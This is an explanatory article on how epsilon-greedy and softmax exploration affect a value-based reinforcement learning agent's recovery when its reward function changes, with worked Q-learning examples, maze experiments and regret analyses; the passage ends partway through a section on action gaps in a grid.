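# Epsilon-greedy and softmax exploration when the reward function changes during training

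## Value-based agents, exploration and changes of reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A value-based agent estimates how much reward each action leads to and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. It must sometimes try the others, because otherwise it can't discover that one of its estimates is too low. Epsilon-greedy and softmax exploration are two common rules for doing this. If the reward function changes during training, the agent's estimates still reflect the old rewards, and how it explores largely determines how soon it collects the evidence to correct them.

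### States, rewards and action values

At each step, the agent observes a state s, such as a robot's position or the layout of a game board, and takes an action a. It then receives a numerical reward r and moves to a new state s′. The reward function R(s, a) gives the average reward for taking action a in state s. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state.

The agent aims to maximize the discounted sum of its future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much less later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35.

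The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. An agent that knew the true values for the best policy would have nothing left to work out, because it could simply take the action with the largest value in every state. Christopher Watkins devised Q-learning in 1989 as a way to approach those values from experience alone, without a map of the environment. After each step the agent changes one entry:

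Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The target is r + γ max_b Q(s′, b), the reward just received plus the highest estimated value of any action b in the next state s′, discounted by γ. The bracketed term is the error, the target minus the old estimate, and the step size α is the fraction of that error the agent corrects.

A delivery robot at a junction can turn left, turn right or wait, and its current value estimates for these actions are 1.0, 0.8 and 0. The step size is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The robot turns right, receives a reward of 0.5, and reaches a state whose best action has an estimated value of 1.0. The target is 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.4, so the error is 0.6 and the estimate for turning right rises from 0.8 to 0.86. If the same thing happens on each later attempt, the estimate rises to 0.914, 0.963 and then 1.006. After the fourth attempt, the estimate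 for turning right is higher than the estimate for turning left, assuming that left really is worth 1.0.

### Why an agent that never explores can stay wrong

A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, makes none of those four attempts. The estimate for left is higher, so the robot turns left. Because Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action the agent took, the estimate for right stays at 0.8 forever.

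Overestimates mostly correct themselves. If the estimate for turning left were too high, the robot would keep turning left, earn less than estimated, and lower the estimate until another action looked better. Underestimated actions are the problem, and a change of reward can create many of them at once.

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the estimates converge to the true optimal values with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The proof also assumes bounded rewards, a table with a separate entry for each state and action, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. They conceded that infinite repetition is a strong condition, but argued that under the theorem's other assumptions no method could guarantee an optimal policy with a weaker one.

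Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, noted that greedy learning need not reach the optimum, but listed applications where it had worked very well, including a world-class backgammon program, elevator control and space shuttle scheduling. One plausible reason it worked in backgammon is that the dice lead the player into a wide range of positions anyway. A designer can't count on other tasks to provide this variety.

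### Epsilon-greedy and softmax

Epsilon-greedy exploration uses one number, ε, between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, and with probability ε it draws an action uniformly at random from all of them, the best-looking one included. With m actions and no ties, the probabilities are:

best-looking action: 1 − ε + ε/m

every other action: ε/m

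Softmax exploration, also known as Boltzmann exploration, makes the probability of an action depend on its estimated value:

P(a in s) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/T)

T is the temperature, a positive number in the same units as the values. A high temperature brings the probabilities close together, and a temperature near zero makes the agent almost greedy. For the robot at its junction the two rules give:

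| Action | Estimated value | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Softmax, T = 0.1 | Softmax, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.0 | 93.3% | 88.1% | 45.7% |
| Right | 0.8 | 3.3% | 11.9% | 37.4% |
| Wait | 0 | 3.3% | 0.004% | 16.8% |

With softmax at the low temperature, the robot tries right more than three times as often as it does with epsilon-greedy. It waits about once in 25,000 visits to the junction, compared with once in 30 under epsilon-greedy. At a temperature of 1, it takes the action with the highest estimated value less than half the time. Readers therefore can't tell much about an agent's behavior from the word "softmax" alone. They also need the temperature and a rough idea of how large the values are.

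Softmax chooses an action exp(−gap/T) times as often as the best-looking one, where the action gap is the difference between their estimated values and T is the temperature. For the action *right* at T = 0.1, the gap is 0.2 and the ratio is exp(−2), about 14%. The textbook section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* illustrates the same ratio with a gap of 2 and a temperature of 1. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the gaps by ten, so a softmax agent at the same temperature becomes much greedier, while an epsilon-greedy agent would behave exactly as before.

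Singh and colleagues describe this difference in terms of ranks. Epsilon-greedy depends only on which action ranks first, whereas no rule based on ranks alone can reproduce softmax. Which property is better depends on how accurate the estimates are. If they are roughly right, it makes sense to explore the actions that look nearly as good as the best, and the textbook section recommends softmax-style choice for that reason. The drawback is that softmax still uses the estimates to decide what to explore when they are wrong.

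Both rules also ignore how often the agent has tried an action, so an estimate from one unlucky attempt carries the same weight as an average over a thousand. Keeping counts can mislead the agent after a change of reward, though, because an action it tried often under the old reward will look well understood. Szita and Lőrincz (2008), in *The many faces of optimism*, note that under either rule exploration time may grow exponentially with the number of states. Reaching a distant state can take a long run of exploratory actions that all happen to go the right way. Epsilon-greedy is still very common, which *Reannealing of Decaying Exploration Based On Heuristic Measure in Deep Q-Network* (2020) attributes to its simplicity, good results in practice and the ease of adding it to Q-learning.

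### Softmax exploration and soft Q-learning

Softmax exploration is easily confused with soft Q-learning. In softmax exploration, the agent uses the formula above only to pick actions. It still learns ordinary Q-values, with the maximum over next actions in the target. Soft Q-learning also changes the values the agent learns.

The link between them is entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. The softmax probabilities are exactly the ones that maximise the average value of the chosen action plus T times the entropy. An agent that uses them only to choose actions gets no credit for that second term. In soft Q-learning the entropy counts as part of the return, and the target becomes:

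r + γ T ln Σ_b exp(Q(s′, b)/T)

Suppose the next state is the junction, where the three actions have values 1.0, 0.8 and 0. Ordinary Q-learning values this state at 1.0, the highest of the three. Soft Q-learning with T = 1 values it at about 1.78, of which 0.76 is the average action value under the softmax policy and the rest is an entropy bonus for keeping options open. With T = 0.1, the soft value is 1.01, nearly the same as in ordinary Q-learning.

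Raising the temperature of softmax exploration in Q-learning changes which actions the agent tries, but not the values it is trying to estimate. In soft Q-learning, raising the temperature changes the correct values themselves, so the agent has to learn them again. Results from one setting therefore may not hold in the other. Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used relative of soft Q-learning that handles continuous actions such as motor forces, also includes entropy in its objective and adjusts the weight on it automatically. In *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) expected this to make it more robust to a changing environment than a deep Q-network with basic epsilon-greedy exploration.

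### Step size, on-policy learning and the replay buffer

The step size determines how long an old estimate influences the current one. With a constant α of 0.1, the old estimate keeps 90% of its weight after one update and about 35% after ten. A plain average, which gives the nth observation a step size of 1/n, suits a fixed task and, unlike a constant step size, meets the conditions of Watkins and Dayan's theorem, but it adapts too slowly when the reward function changes. After a thousand observations under the old reward, a plain average needs another thousand to get halfway to a new, fixed target, while a constant step size of 0.1 gets past halfway in seven.

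Q-learning is an off-policy method, so it learns the value of the policy that currently looks best, regardless of which actions the agent takes. An on-policy method learns the value of the agent's own behaviour, including its exploratory actions. The standard example is Sarsa, which replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with the value of the action the agent takes next.

On-policy and off-policy values can rank actions differently. Singh and colleagues built a three-state example with a discount factor of 0.9 in which one action is worth 75.8 and the alternative 74.9 if the agent never explores. If the agent explores on half of its steps, the order reverses, with values of 58.6 and 58.8, because exploration sometimes leads it to take a later action that reduces its return. Each ordering is correct for the corresponding behaviour. Exploration therefore affects the data that both kinds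 of agent collect, but it also changes the values that an on-policy agent is learning to estimate.

A replay buffer stores past transitions, each made up of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The agent samples these transitions at random and learns from each one many times, so it needs much less data. The deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table of action values with a neural network, depends on a replay buffer. So do many other off-policy agents, since they can learn from actions that an earlier version of the policy chose. Watkins and Dayan had already noted that an agent could reuse remembered episodes in this way, but that this would bias its learning towards the particular sample it had seen. The bias gets worse when the reward function changes, because the stored transitions still contain the old reward.

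### What counts as a change of reward

The reward function changes when the same action in the same state starts to earn a different reward on average. A slot machine that pays out at random with fixed odds has a constant reward function, because its average payout stays the same. A change in how the world responds to actions is a change in dynamics, although both kinds of change are often called non-stationary reinforcement learning. Störck and colleagues tested both. In one of their tasks, a car's engine slowly weakens, which changes the dynamics. In two others, the reward function changes. A lander has two pads, and the rewarded pad switches at random moments. In ChooseBox, a small grid world where the agent has to pick up one of two boxes, the reward changes sign at set times.

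Outside such test tasks, a designer may change the reward deliberately, for example by adding a penalty after seeing the agent collect points in an unintended way, or by adjusting the weights after deciding that safety matters more than speed. The goal may also change without the designer's involvement, as when customers start ordering from a different part of the city and the delivery robot's best route changes. In other cases, the reward comes from a reward model, usually a neural network that developers have fitted to human judgements. Each time the developers refit the model to new judgements, the reward function changes, perhaps slightly and perhaps in places that nobody has checked.

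Convergence theorems are of limited help here. Watkins and Dayan's proof assumes that the average reward depends only on the state and the action, which is no longer true when the reward function changes. After a single change, the theorem still applies to the new task because it allows any starting values, including the old estimates. The agent will eventually converge if it keeps trying every action in every state, but the theorem puts no limit on how long that takes. Repeated changes remove even this guarantee. Designers also commonly let exploration decay during training, which, as Singh and colleagues pointed out, lets behaviour settle on the best actions but slows the agent's ability to adapt.

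All of this concerns agents that act on learned values. Most reinforcement learning on language models instead uses policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, making an output more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. These methods may also learn values, but they use them to judge sampled outputs rather than to choose among actions. "Temperature" also has a different meaning in a language model, where it divides the network's scores for possible next words. Those scores are not estimates of reward.

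Störck and colleagues also tested Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an on-policy policy-gradient method that has no store of outdated transitions to unlearn. PPO earned the highest average return on three of their six changing tasks but failed to learn at all on ChooseBox. Given these mixed results, an epsilon or temperature setting that works well for a Q-learning agent is at most a hypothesis to test on a language model.

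## Working out what a reward change does to the agent's old values

A reward change leaves some of the agent's old values too high and others too low, and the two errors have very different consequences. It helps to work out which error a change produces before choosing an exploration rule or raising epsilon.

An old value Q(s, a) is too high if it is more than the total discounted reward the agent could now get by taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and too low if it is less. Values include future rewards, so an action's old value can be wrong even if its own reward never changed. If the customers at the end of a street stop ordering, turning into that street also becomes less valuable to the delivery robot.

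Most changes fall under one of these types:

- The preferred action gets worse. Its old value is now too high, and the others are still right.
- An action the agent avoids gets better. Its old value is now too low.
- The goal moves. The actions that lead to the old goal have values that are too high, and the actions that lead to the new one have values that are too low.
- The sign of the reward flips. Actions that used to earn rewards are overvalued, and actions that used to incur penalties are undervalued.
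- The reward drifts slowly. The values of actions the agent takes often stay nearly right, while the rest go out of date in either direction.

Rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it can shift every value without changing the best action. This matters mostly for agents that train on a reward model while developers update it.

A designer who has both reward functions can apply them to the same sample of recorded transitions to see where the reward rose and where it fell. This check can miss increases for actions the agent neglected, because the recordings come mostly from actions it already preferred.

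### Values that are too high correct themselves

Take an agent with two actions, A and B, each of which ends the task at once, so that only the immediate reward counts. A has always paid 1 and B has always paid 0.5, and the agent's estimates match. Then the reward for A falls to 0. With a step size of 0.1, each further try of A leaves 90% of the old estimate:

0.90, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.53, 0.48

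After the seventh try, A's estimated value is lower than B's, so even a purely greedy agent switches to B. By then it has lost 3.5 units of reward, 0.5 for each of the seven tries.

If A had fallen only to 0.45, the agent would have taken 23 tries to switch, but it would have lost only 0.05 of reward on each, or 1.15 in total. A small drop takes longer to correct but does less harm in the meantime. The step size matters more than the size of the drop, because an agent that uses a plain average over a long history would take far longer to switch.

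If the reward for A stays at 1 and the reward for B rises from 0.5 to 2, the greedy agent keeps choosing A. It receives exactly the reward it predicted, so it has no error to learn from, and it gets 1 unit less than B would give on every try, indefinitely. Four tries of B would raise its estimate of B from 0.5 to 1.02, but A still looks better after each of the first three, so the agent has to choose B four times by exploration. How long that takes depends on the exploration rule.

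The agent corrects values that are too high but not values that are too low. In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2017) describe a tension between taking the action with the highest expected value and avoiding "starving" the others, and they list changing problems among the cases where it arises. If the agent never takes an action, that action can improve by any amount without affecting the agent's behavior.

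The designer's monitoring may also miss a reward change. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) simulated a traffic signal and tracked the total reward per episode to detect changes. The detector caught an increase in traffic but missed a later decrease, because the new rewards lay within the range already recorded. The agent still did better, since lighter traffic is easier to manage. A rise in the reward for an action the agent never takes would be even harder to detect, because it doesn't change the rewards the agent receives.

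Designers sometimes use the asymmetry by setting every initial estimate above anything the task can yield. Each action the agent tries then turns out worse than predicted, so even a greedy agent moves on to the next. This works only once, at the start of training, because learning has already lowered those estimates by the time the reward changes.

The correction also depends on the agent taking the overvalued action. If the agent no longer visits a state, an inflated value for it stays unchanged in a table but can grow in a neural network. Störck and colleagues saw this growth with a deep Q-network in their weakening-engine task, MountainCar, where the car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Every step gives a reward of −1, so no true value can be above −1, yet the network assigned large positive values around the goal. Double DQN, a variant designed to limit overestimation, still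 produced values of about 6,000. They attributed this to the network learning from its own estimates over an unusually long run. Outdated values could grow in the same way after a reward change.

### A sign flip sends the agent through its actions in the old order

When the reward changes sign, the ranking of the actions reverses. A greedy agent still tries actions in descending order of their old values.

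Suppose five actions used to pay 1.0, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and now cost the same amounts. All five old values are too high. With a step size of 0.1, the agent's estimate for the first action falls below 0.7 after two tries, so it turns to the second. It then alternates between the actions whose estimates are currently highest, and each remaining action gets its first try when all the estimates above it have fallen far enough:

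| Old reward | New reward | First try after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −1.0 | step 1 |
| 0.7 | −0.7 | step 3 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | step 6 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | step 13 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | step 22 |

The action that is now best is the last one the agent reaches. Before settling on it for good, the agent tries the other four actions a total of 37 times. It still reaches the best action without exploring, because every old value was too high.

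A greedy agent can fail to find the actions that are now best if some of the old rewards were negative. For example, the five actions might have given rewards of 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1 before the flip. After it, the agent tries each of the first two actions seven times, until both estimates are below zero, and then switches to the third, which still gives the 0 it expects. The last two actions now give 0.5 and 1, but their estimates are still −0.5 and −1, so the agent never tries them and keeps receiving 0.

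In ChooseBox, the grid world in which Störck and colleagues reversed the reward, the agent receives a reward between 1 and 10 for picking up the correct box, depending on how quickly it does so, and an equal penalty for picking up the wrong one. It receives zero if the episode runs out of time. Every 500,000 steps the boxes swap roles but look the same. An agent that learned to avoid one box and is then penalized for taking the other can avoid further penalties by taking neither.

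The deep Q-network averaged 0.7 per episode over all of training, and the best of the six methods averaged 1.6. Such low averages are consistent with this kind of avoidance, but an agent that picked the right box only slightly more often than the wrong one would also score near zero.

When the reward for an action comes many steps later, negating the old values does not give the new ones. The old values were based on the agent then choosing the actions that earned the most reward under the old function. Those choices are now wrong, so the agent also has to learn which actions to take after the first one.

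### A moved goal leaves errors along two routes

When the goal moves, the agent gives up its old route more slowly than the two-action example suggests. Suppose the delivery robot's usual route takes ten moves and only the last one earns a reward. On the first trip after that reward disappears, Q-learning lowers only the estimate for the last move, because each earlier move still leads to a state with its old, high value. On the second trip, the estimate for the ninth move falls too. The estimate for the first move, where the robot decides which way to go, doesn't start to fall until the tenth trip. The robot may also waste time circling near the old goal, since the surrounding states have inflated values too.

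Finding the new route is a separate problem, because the agent's values for it are too low. De la Rosa and colleagues tested a Q-learning agent on a 9 × 9 grid with a reward of 100 at the goal and a penalty of 1 elsewhere. The agent started in the center, and they swapped the goal between opposite corners every 300 episodes. Epsilon decayed at the beginning and never rose again. After the first swap, the agent took an average of 256 episodes to converge on the new goal. After the second and third, it did not converge within the 300 episodes available. The researchers attributed these failures to the low exploration rate by then.

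Intermediate rewards make a moved goal easier to notice. In the experiments of Störck and colleagues, the lander gets small rewards for approaching the correct pad, so changing the correct pad affects its rewards long before it lands. They therefore expected the agent to pick up the change fairly quickly. But the deep Q-network (DQN) averaged −281 on this task, against −111 for a copy that stopped learning after 200,000 of the million steps. A clear signal evidently isn't enough if the rest of the learning process handles it badly, and Störck and colleagues suspected that DQN's epsilon schedule was again part of the problem.

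### Slow drift makes neglected values unreliable

An agent can track slow drift in the reward for an action it keeps taking. If the reward for action A falls by 0.001 on every step and the agent takes A each time with a step size of 0.1, its estimate settles only 0.009 above the true reward. The same rate of drift produces an error of 1 in the estimate for an action the agent has not tried for 1,000 steps.

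Störck and colleagues give a general bound. If the correct value of an action changes by at most Δ per step, an estimate the agent has not updated for τ steps is wrong by at most its original error plus Δτ. The bound applies in both directions because an untried action may have become better or worse, and the agent has no evidence of which.

This also affects when a greedy agent abandons an action whose reward is declining. Suppose A's reward starts at 1 and falls slowly, while the agent's estimate for B is 0.5. The agent switches when A falls to about 0.5. If B has meanwhile risen to 0.8, the agent should have switched much earlier, but its decision depends on what B was worth when it last tried B.

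### The blocking maze and the shortcut maze

*Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) presented Dyna, a design in which the agent also learns a model of its environment. The model records where each action led and the reward that followed. Between real steps, the agent simulates steps with the model and updates its values from them as it would from real ones. This spreads new information much faster. Without the simulated steps, each trip through a maze extends the learned route by only one step.

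In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested three such agents in mazes that changed partway through. Dyna-Q used Q-learning, Dyna-Q+ added an exploration bonus to Dyna-Q, and Dyna-AHC stored its policy separately from its values. Each agent took ten simulated steps for every real one. Moving a wall changes the dynamics, not the reward function, but like a reward change, it makes old values too high or too low.

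In the blocking maze, the agents had 1,000 steps to learn a short path to the goal. Sutton then blocked that path, opened a longer one and let them continue for another 2,000 steps. Averaged over 50 runs, both Q-learning agents found the new path after about 800 steps. With the old path blocked, the agents stopped earning rewards, their value estimates fell, and they began to try other directions.

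Dyna-AHC earned almost no reward after the change, possibly because it had to unlearn a stored policy as well as its values. This suggests that the self-correction in the two-action example depends on the agent choosing actions directly from its values.

In the shortcut maze, the agents spent 3,000 steps learning a long path. Sutton then opened a shorter one but left the path they knew unchanged. Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut, while Dyna-Q and Dyna-AHC kept taking the long path. Their reward rate had not changed and their models still contained the old wall, so further practice could only confirm that the long path was best.

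Adding a little epsilon-greedy exploration would hardly have helped. With four possible moves and ε = 0.1, the agent makes any particular non-preferred move 2.5% of the time. If it needs five such moves in a row to reach the gap, its chance of getting there on any one attempt is about one in 100 million.

### How the Dyna-Q+ bonus finds the shortcut

Dyna-Q+ keeps a clock for each action in each state, which counts the steps since the agent last tried that action for real. In simulated steps, it replaces the recorded reward r with:

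r + κ√τ

Here τ is the time on the clock and κ (kappa) is a small constant that sets the strength of the bonus. With κ = 0.01, an action gets a bonus of 0.1 after 100 steps untried and a bonus of 1 after 10,000. The bonus only raises the values the agent learns from practice, and the agent doesn't receive it in the real maze.

Where the shortcut has opened, the old model still predicts that the agent will hit the wall and stay where it was. The simulated agent can therefore repeat the move and collect the bonus each time. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 0.1 per attempt can add up to a value of 1, as much as one visit to the goal. Q-learning then passes this value back through the neighboring states until the moves that lead towards the wall look best even from far away. The agent walks there and tries the move, and it either finds the shortcut or hits a wall that is still in place,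 in which case the clock returns to zero and the bonus disappears.

The bonus makes neglected actions look too good, so the agent tries them and corrects value estimates that would otherwise stay too low. The bonus depends on how recently the agent tried an action, not how often, so having tried it many times under the old reward doesn't stop the agent from trying it again.

Dyna-Q+ learned the original long path faster than the other agents, but its continual checking meant that it earned rewards at a slightly lower rate over the 3,000 steps before the shortcut opened. Sutton expected it to eventually fall behind Dyna-Q in a maze that never changes, and suggested tuning the bonus to how changeable the environment is. He also noted that his mazes were small enough to use tables and try every action in every state. An agent that sees camera images rarely meets exactly the same state twice,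 so keeping a separate clock for every state and action is impractical.

### Matching the response to the change

| Type of change | What a greedy agent does | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| The preferred action gets worse | Switches after enough poor results | A constant step size; little or no extra exploration if the alternatives' values are right |
| An avoided action gets better | Carries on as before | Enough exploration to try that action several times |
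| The goal moves | Slowly abandons the old route and may not find the new one | Fast correction along the old route and exploration that can reach distant states |
| The sign flips | Works down from its old favorite and may stop at an action worth nothing | Exploration of the actions with the lowest old values, or a way to discard those values |
| The reward drifts slowly | Tracks the action it takes and loses track of the rest | A constant step size and regular retries of every action |

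## Choosing between epsilon-greedy and softmax exploration

Epsilon-greedy tries a neglected action at a constant rate, while softmax tries it at a rate that depends on the action gap. When a reward change makes a neglected action the best one, softmax can therefore recover several times faster than epsilon-greedy or more than a hundred times slower, depending on the temperature.

### Waiting for an avoided action that has improved

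Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, A and B, and either one ends the task. The reward for A is always 1. The reward for B was 0 and is now 2, but the agent's estimates still match the old rewards, so a greedy agent would never try B. With a step size of 0.1, successive tries raise the estimate for B to 0.20, 0.38, 0.54, 0.69, 0.82, 0.94 and 1.04, so it first exceeds A's estimate of 1 after the seventh try.

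An action that the agent takes with probability p comes up once every 1/p steps on average. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 and two actions takes B with probability 0.05, so each try takes 20 steps on average and all seven take 140. The wait is inversely proportional to ε. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) gives an example with the same scaling, where the agent takes on the order of 1/ε episodes to first try a neglected action.

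Under softmax, the average wait for the next try of B is 1 + exp(gap/T). The gap shrinks after every try, so the waits get shorter:

| Try of B | Gap before the try | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Softmax, T = 0.1 | Softmax, T = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 20 steps | 22,027 steps | 20.0 steps |
| 2 | 0.80 | 20 | 2,982 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 20 | 494 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 20 | 99 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 20 | 24 | 3.5 |
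| 6 | 0.18 | 20 | 7 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 20 | 3 | 2.2 |
| All seven | | 140 | about 25,600 | 52 |

At a temperature of 0.1, waiting for the first try of B accounts for about 86% of the average total wait. The wait also varies widely between runs, and about one run in ten would go 50,000 steps without trying B.

Noisy rewards can make this worse. Suppose B gives a reward of either 5 or −1 with equal odds, so its average is still 2. If the first try gives −1, the estimate for B drops to −0.1, and the average wait for the next try rises to about 60,000 steps under softmax at T = 0.1 but stays at 20 under epsilon-greedy.

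### Matching the rules before the change

Comparing ε = 0.1 with T = 0.1 is unfair to softmax, because equal values of ε and T don't produce equal amounts of exploration. Before the reward changed, the epsilon-greedy agent took B on 5% of its steps and the softmax agent took it on 0.005%. A fairer comparison sets T so that both agents explore at the same rate under the old reward. Softmax takes B 5% of the time when exp(1/T) = 19, so T is about 0.34.

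Both agents wait 20 steps for their first try of B, but softmax needs only 52 steps for all seven tries, as the last column of the table shows. Each good result from B makes the softmax agent more likely to try it again, whereas the epsilon-greedy agent keeps trying it at the same 5% rate until its estimate for B passes its estimate for A. Before their estimates cross, the epsilon-greedy agent takes A 133 times and the softmax agent takes it 45 times, losing 1 unit of reward each time. Before the reward function changed, both agents lost the same amount of reward to exploration.

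Epsilon-greedy then switches abruptly, from taking B 5% of the time to 95%. Softmax goes from 45% to 53% on the same try. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls softmax the smoother rule in this sense. Softmax loses some of its lead by switching gradually, but it still reaches 90% after about 70 steps in total, half as many as epsilon-greedy needs to switch.

Softmax can also recover as quickly as epsilon-greedy while exploring less. At a temperature of about 0.233, it chooses B only 1.3% of the time before the change and, like epsilon-greedy, needs about 140 steps to recover. At a temperature of 0.2, it needs about 250 steps.

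Neither rule is faster in general, because the result depends on the action gap relative to the temperature. A designer can match the two rules for only one gap at a time. With T = 0.34, softmax first tries an action with a gap of 0.5 after about 5 steps, and an action with a gap of 2 after about 360. Epsilon-greedy takes 20 steps in both cases.

### One temperature for every gap

Softmax's temperature is hard to set even when rewards are fixed. In *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2017) studied softmax on bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among actions and there are no states. They showed that if the temperature moves in only one direction, the agent either spends too long on poor actions or can fail to identify the best one. They found a schedule that avoids both outcomes, but the designer must know in advance the number of steps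 and the gap in average reward between the best action and the next best. If the reward function changes during training, a value for the gap that was correct at the start may no longer be.

*Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to Q-learning with states and bounds the regret, the total reward the agent loses by not behaving optimally. The softmax agent lowers its temperature as 1/(b ln n), where n is the number of steps so far and b is a constant. It then chooses an action with gap g with probability roughly n^(−bg).

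The constant b must be small enough that the agent keeps trying actions with the largest possible gap, since any of them might be undervalued, but large enough that the agent stops taking actions that really are slightly worse. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, values can reach 10, and the proof holds only if b is at most 0.0125. If the smallest true gap is 0.1, the bound on regret after N steps then grows as N^0.9994, which is hardly better than losing a constant amount on every step.

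Their remedy is to add an exploration floor, a minimum probability with which the agent tries every action, whatever its estimated value. With K actions, the probability of action a becomes:

P(a in s) = ε/K + (1 − ε) × softmax probability of a

When ε and the temperature both decrease slowly, the bound grows at a rate close to N^0.9, regardless of the gaps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 250,000 after a million steps, compared with about 990,000 for N^0.9994. Methods that add a bonus for uncertain actions have a bound of about √N, or 1,000. These are all upper limits on losses under a fixed reward, so they don't predict how fast an agent recovers from a change in the reward.

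In the two-action example with T = 0.1, a floor of 0.05 for each action (ε = 0.1) cuts the total wait from about 25,600 steps to about 96. The floor provides the first few tries, and softmax speeds up the last few. The combination is faster than epsilon-greedy with the same ε, and the designer doesn't have to guess how large the gap will be.

Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, ran Q-learning with the same mixture of uniform and softmax choice. They kept the temperature at 0.1 and varied ε from 0.01 to 0.1. With a smaller ε, the agent's policy converged more slowly but ended closer to the optimum. When both ε and the temperature were zero, learning did not converge.

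### With many actions, softmax favors the old runners-up

With more than two actions, the rules also differ in which alternatives they try. Suppose the delivery robot can take four routes with estimated values of 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. At T = 0.2, softmax spends about 30% of its choices on the three inferior routes. Epsilon-greedy does the same with ε at about 0.4, but it divides those choices equally:

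| Route that becomes the best | Old estimate | Average wait for first try, softmax | Average wait for first try, epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old second choice | 0.8 | 4 steps | 10 steps |
| Old third choice | 0.4 | 29 steps | 10 steps |
| Old last choice | 0 | 211 steps | 10 steps |

Softmax suits reward changes that reorder the actions with the highest estimated values. For example, if a designer adds a small penalty for noise, the new best route was probably already nearly as good as the old one. Epsilon-greedy is a better fit when a change makes a low-valued action the best one, as a sign flip or the removal of a large penalty can. A designer who doesn't know which kind of change to expect has another reason to combine softmax with an exploration floor.

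Softmax also explores more in total when there are more actions. At T = 0.2, a single alternative with a gap of 1 gets 0.7% of the agent's choices, but 99 such alternatives together get 40%. Under epsilon-greedy, the total never exceeds ε, so each alternative gets a smaller share as the number of actions grows. With ε = 0.1 and 100 actions, the agent tries a given alternative once in 1,000 steps on average.

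### Sequences of exploratory actions

The improved reward often lies several steps off the usual route, so a single exploratory action isn't enough to reach it. An epsilon-greedy agent with K actions takes n particular non-greedy actions in a row with probability (ε/K)^n. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the chance of three such actions in a row is about 1 in 64,000. Doubling ε makes three in a row 8 times as likely and five in a row 32 times as likely.

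With softmax, the chance of taking several non-greedy actions in a row depends on the sum of their gaps in estimated value from the greedy actions. Suppose the agent passes through three states with two actions each, at a temperature of 0.1. If the gap is 0.1 in each state, the agent takes all three non-greedy actions about once in 51 attempts. If each gap is 1, it takes them about once in 10 trillion attempts. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 takes them once in 8,000 attempts in either case. After the reward changes, softmax can therefore easily find a detour that used to look slightly worse, but it has almost no chance of finding one that used to look much worse.

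On a longer detour, the acceleration seen in the two-action example also starts later. In that example, every try of B gave a reward of 2 and raised its estimate, but the early steps of a longer detour may give no new reward until the agent reaches the end. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* gives an example of this kind, in which no estimate changes until the agent first reaches a particular state, so softmax cannot start to favor the actions that lead there before then.

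*MaxInfoRL* (2024) describes both rules as undirected because the agent explores by sampling random sequences of actions. *Reinforcement Learning* says this can cause "dithering", in which an epsilon-greedy agent keeps switching actions, and recommends εz-greedy, a simple variant that repeats each randomly chosen exploratory action for a random number of steps. If one repetition in ten lasts at least five steps, an agent with four actions and ε = 0.1 starts a run of five moves in a given direction about once in 400 steps. In the shortcut maze, the chance without repetition was about one in 100 million. Repetition helps less when the detour has many turns.

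### How large the action gaps are in a grid

To choose a temperature, a designer needs to know roughly how large the action gaps are. In a simple grid, it is possible to calculate them. Suppose the only reward is R, which the agent receives on reaching the goal, and the agent is d steps away. If it steps towards the goal and continues by the shortest route, the reward arrives on step d and is worth Rγ^(d−1) now. If it steps away first, it needs two extra steps, so the value is Rγ^(d+1). The gap is the difference:

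gap = Rγ^(d−1) × (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.9, the second factor is 0.19. One wrong step costs little because the agent can simply turn around, so the gap is much smaller than the reward. It also shrinks with distance. At most positions in an open grid, two of the four moves lead closer to the goal and two lead away from it. A softmax agent at T = 0.1 that has learned the correct values then behaves as follows:

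| Distance to goal | Gap for R = 1 | Moves towards the goal, R = 1 | Moves towards the goal, R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.125 | 78% | practically 100% |
| 10 | 0.074 | 68% | practically 100% |
| 20 | 0.026 | 56% | practically 100% |
| 40 | 0.003 | 51% | 96% |

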